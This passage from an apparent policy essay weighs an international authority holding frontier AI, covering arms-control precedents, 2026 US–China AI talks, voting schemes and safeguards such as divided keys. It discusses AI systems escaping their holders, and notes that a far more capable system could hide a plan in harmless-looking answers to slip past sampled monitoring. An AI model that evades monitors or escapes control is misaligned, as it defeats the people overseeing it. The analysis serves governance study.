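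Most countries have no frontier AI, so they would give up only the possibility of building it later. In return they could receive medicines, software repairs and access to better models. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite research in which formal guarantees to share the benefits led some weaker states to drop out of a race. A treaty could reserve a fixed share of the authority's computing time for poorer members. They could check this more easily than a general promise to share benefits. Even so, Emery-Xu and colleagues expect countries of the Global South to hesitate before trusting developed nations with so much power. These countries have lived for half a century under a nuclear treaty with one set of rules for the five recognised nuclear powers and another for everyone else.

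Support might also fade if the authority did its job well. After the Cold War, the looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaced the strict committee through which Western states had controlled exports to communist countries. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that such controls may take more effort to maintain as the danger shrinks. After ten years without a serious AI accident, members might wonder why they were still paying for inspectors and forgoing better systems of their own.

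### Has a great power ever given up such a weapon?

Emery-Xu and colleagues claim that no major power has clearly restricted a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They list arms-control treaties back to the mid-nineteenth century and find no precedent for verified limits of this kind on major powers. Their claim is about agreed limits on development, but it applies equally to an international monopoly, because states that join one also stop developing the technology.

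The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a poor example of restraint. The major powers agreed not to develop or stockpile biological weapons, but the Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. The signatories had left out inspections because they did not believe inspections could work, and they signed anyway because violations would not critically threaten their security. A germ weapon could harm the side that used it, and British analysts thought it would add a "negligible additional deterrent effect" to the hydrogen bomb. But Soviet leaders evidently found biological weapons useful even with a large nuclear arsenal, which casts some doubt on the idea that states gave them up because they were useless.

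The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, also from 1972, limited defences against nuclear missiles. It also forbade the two sides to develop or test defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the treaty too narrowly, as a limit on deploying a technology that would not have changed the strategic balance. They point out that the United States withdrew once the technology began to look viable. The treaty lasted thirty years, but each side had a substitute for defences because it could still deter an attack with its own missiles.

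The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 kept nuclear weapons out of orbit, where few people thought they would be militarily effective and where other states could easily see them. It banned putting the weapons there but did not ban developing them.

Three other treaties are harder tests:

- In 1922 the five leading naval powers agreed to scrap many of their battleships, then the most powerful weapons in the world, and mostly stopped building new ones for ten years. They built large cruisers and other warships instead. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving.
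- Under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 of them. Both could still reach the same targets from aircraft, ships and submarines.
- The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans development as well as possession. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Gas had never worked reliably against troops with masks, and both countries had conventional and nuclear weapons.

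The claim passes these tests, partly because it is hard to refute. Almost every weapon has a partial substitute, so a defender of the claim can usually find one after the fact. There have also been few great powers and few weapons this important, so the lack of a precedent is only moderate evidence that states would refuse.

An army that gave up the most capable AI could still use permitted systems to guide its drones and analyse its photographs, and a nuclear power could still deter an invasion with its missiles. That would be enough for defence unless a stronger system could find the country's submarines or disable the networks that carry its military orders. If the authority had such a system, every nuclear power would need to be sure that nobody would use the system against it.

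### Where governments stood in late 2026

AI was a main subject when the UN General Assembly opened in September 2026. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing" of the technology, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. The next day the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. They asked for cooperation between countries, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

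Later that month Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and the companies keep their models.

#### The dialogue between the United States and China

In September, the two governments also held their first official talks on AI under Trump's current presidency, but they described the talks differently. The White House said the countries had set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, and planned another exchange by November (*US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026). It also said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). China's commerce ministry described a first dialogue on artificial intelligence within the existing trade consultations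 (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). This suggests Beijing may treat AI as one part of a wider bargain over tariffs and chips.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. He added that they should have "no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

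Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. The Chinese account said only that AI should stay under human control and didn't mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The same article says Xi and President Biden agreed on a narrower rule in 2024, that humans must make decisions about using nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the new understanding.

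It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November. But in December Free Press Journal, relaying the South China Morning Post, described the dialogue's status as unclear and said that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen.

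#### Who was asking for an international holder

None of these governments or company heads asked for an international body to hold the most capable systems. Twenty-one countries and the European Commission came closest when they raised the possibility of an oversight body, but it would leave the systems with their current owners. Xi's proposal that the UN take a leading role in regulating AI would do the same.

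Campaigners also asked for other measures. Aguirre wanted every country to license AI companies, make them liable for harm, and halt work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Although he had helped devise MAGIC, Miotti (2026) called for a ban in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, also wanted a ban, along with a pause in advanced development. Amodei and Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, published new essays on 30 November, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Amodei's essay proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

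Trump had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he told the November summit in Shenzhen that "we have to watch it", according to VOA. An authority that took over American companies' best models would go much further than the rules he was refusing. Governments have changed their minds quickly after a shock. In 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States offered to give up its atomic monopoly. Without such a shock, agreement on a two-tier treaty looked very unlikely at the end of 2026.

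### Who would have the votes

If governments began to negotiate, they would soon argue about who controlled the authority. Under a rule of one state, one vote, the United States and China would together have two of 193 votes if every UN member joined. Smaller states would like that, but the two countries with most of the chips and models to hand over would almost certainly refuse. CERN, the European physics laboratory, gives each member one vote even though richer members pay more, but its members are mostly friendly European states and it holds nothing that could threaten them.

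Giving the United States and China vetoes would reassure them that nobody could use the authority against them, but it would also let each block a new limit, a new director or an inquiry into its own conduct. A veto would be much safer if it applied to starting dangerous work rather than stopping it, because a deadlock would then leave the systems switched off. The treaty could therefore require both countries to approve a larger training run but let either of them halt one.

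#### Votes by contribution

The research organisation Forethought proposes a third arrangement, modelled on Intelsat, an international body founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members owned shares in Intelsat, and larger shares carried more votes. The American member started with 61 percent. Important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's vote, so the American member needed support from other members, who could not outvote it. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 tied shares to each member's use of the satellites and capped each member's vote at 40 percent.

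The leader could thus start the project quickly and give up some control later. In an AI project, members might receive votes in proportion to their computing power in October 2025, with any member's votes above a 40 percent cap going to the others.

| Members | Votes without a cap | Votes with a 40 percent cap |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 77.7 percent | 40 percent |
| China | 16.6 percent | 40 percent |
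| Other six G7 members | 5.7 percent | 20 percent |

Without a cap, the United States would decide everything. With the cap and a simple majority, the six smaller members would decide the outcome whenever the United States and China disagreed. If decisions needed two thirds of the votes, both large members would have to agree to every decision, and the other six would hardly matter. The size of the required majority can therefore matter as much as the shares.

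The Global Environment Facility funds environmental projects in poorer countries. If its council cannot reach a consensus, a decision needs the support of both 60 percent of the members and donors who gave 60 percent of the money. An authority with this rule could not act against most of the world or against its main suppliers, but it might often be deadlocked.

Intelsat is a partly reassuring precedent, because the American government let its share of the votes fall. But no member could have used telephone satellites to dominate the others before the renegotiation. If an AI authority made great progress during an American-led first phase, the United States might no longer need anyone's consent by the time a fairer agreement was due. The Soviet Union also refused to join Intelsat and in 1971 helped found a rival, Intersputnik. That did little harm, but a rival AI authority would restart the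 race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that international bodies tend to reflect the balance of power at the time states create them, and that members contest them more as this balance shifts. The Security Council still has the five permanent members that the victors of 1945 chose. An authority could reallocate votes among its members every few years, but states about to lose votes would resist.

### The danger of a single holder

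An authority with fair voting rules could still become too powerful for its members to control. It could threaten to withdraw services that their hospitals and banks relied on, or use its models to break into their networks. Its officials could also mislead members without breaking any rule. For example, the director could report that a new system was too dangerous for outsiders to examine and ask for a larger budget. If only the authority's own models were good enough to test the claim, members could not check it independently.

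A state, or a group of states, might also gain political control of the authority and shut others out of its benefits, as Emery-Xu and colleagues fear. This could happen gradually through the budget, the supply of chips and the choice of senior staff. In 2002 the United States, which paid more than a fifth of the budget of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, pressed for the removal of the organisation's director, José Bustani. Although the United States had only one vote, like every other member, the members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but by then he had been out of office for more than a year.

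The authority could also lose control of its own systems. In a November 2026 essay that VOA quotes, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, found it "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are.

#### One holder or several

People who prefer several holders argue that one developer's systems could help contain another's if they escaped. On the other hand, each extra holder is another place where an escape can happen. If each had a 1 percent chance of losing control in any year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one loss in 20 years would be

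1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 percent with one holder, and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent with five.

With five holders, the rivals' systems would have to contain about four in five escapes just to reduce the danger to that of a single holder. That seems a lot to expect, since attackers who need only one weakness often have the advantage. But the comparison assumes a single holder would be as careful as each of the five. It might be more careful because nobody would be racing it, or it might grow complacent because no competitor would expose its mistakes.

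### What could restrain the authority

#### Divided keys

Emery-Xu and colleagues propose keys that would prevent a training run from starting without the consent of several powers. These keys offer the most direct protection against a takeover by staff. If five members held keys and a run needed four, four members would have to conspire to misuse the system, but any two could block a run. Requiring all five keys would prevent more abuses but let any one member block every run. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the United States and China would more readily give each other keys to a third party's computers than to their own, which is an advantage of an international site over linked national projects.

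Rival states would also have to understand the mechanism well enough to trust it, and Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that this knowledge could help them tamper with it. If the keys controlled only training, a group that took over the building could still use every model already trained. Members would therefore need keys for running the models too, at least for dangerous tasks such as searching for flaws in military software. They could not approve each of millions of ordinary medical questions, so somebody would have to sort the dangerous requests from the rest.

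#### Several sites and visible sites

Spreading the authority's sites over several countries would keep any one host from controlling it, though every site adds risks of theft and seizure. If the buildings were easy to attack, each major power could also destroy them as a last resort. Emery-Xu and colleagues see a similar situation in Taiwan, which makes a very large share of the world's advanced chips and is highly vulnerable to the leading powers. They suggest borrowing the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's rule against deliberately hiding things from the other side's satellites and sensors. A strike would still come too late if anyone had already copied the weights.

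#### Limits on use

A charter could list what the authority may do, such as medical research and repairing civilian software, and forbid it to spy on members or influence their elections. Members would have to check that it obeyed, and could use the inspectors' tools to record a hash of everything that entered or left its buildings. Teams from rival states could then examine a random sample with help from lower-tier models. They would catch crude abuses, but might miss a plan that a much more capable system had hidden in thousands of harmless-looking answers.

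The members could also forbid the authority from building anything stronger than they knew how to check. The authority's lead would then shrink as the lower tier improved, so the members would have to choose between an authority they could supervise and one that was sure to stay ahead.

#### The alternatives to an authority

How dangerous a single holder looks depends partly on who would otherwise have the systems. In late 2026 the leading models belong to a few American companies, and foreign users have no vote on what happens to those models. A citizen of Kenya would have more say through her country's one seat among many on an international body than she has now. An American would probably have less say than she does now, since she can vote for the government that regulates those companies and can sue them.

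Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider it "perhaps not unlikely" that one actor will get so far ahead that nobody can challenge it. They see no reason to expect whoever wins the AI race to be as restrained as the United States, which did not use its brief atomic monopoly to rule the world. An authority with divided keys would be safer than a single unchallenged actor. It is much less obvious that it would be better than several well-regulated companies in different countries, which could check one another as long as they were not racing too fast to be careful.

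Companies are also easier to take to court than international organisations, which usually have immunity from national courts. This can leave victims with no court that will hear their case. In 2010 UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, where it killed about 10,000 people. Victims sued in New York, but the courts dismissed the case because of the UN's immunity. If an authority's system harmed people on that scale, the victims would need a court that could hear their claims and make the authority pay.
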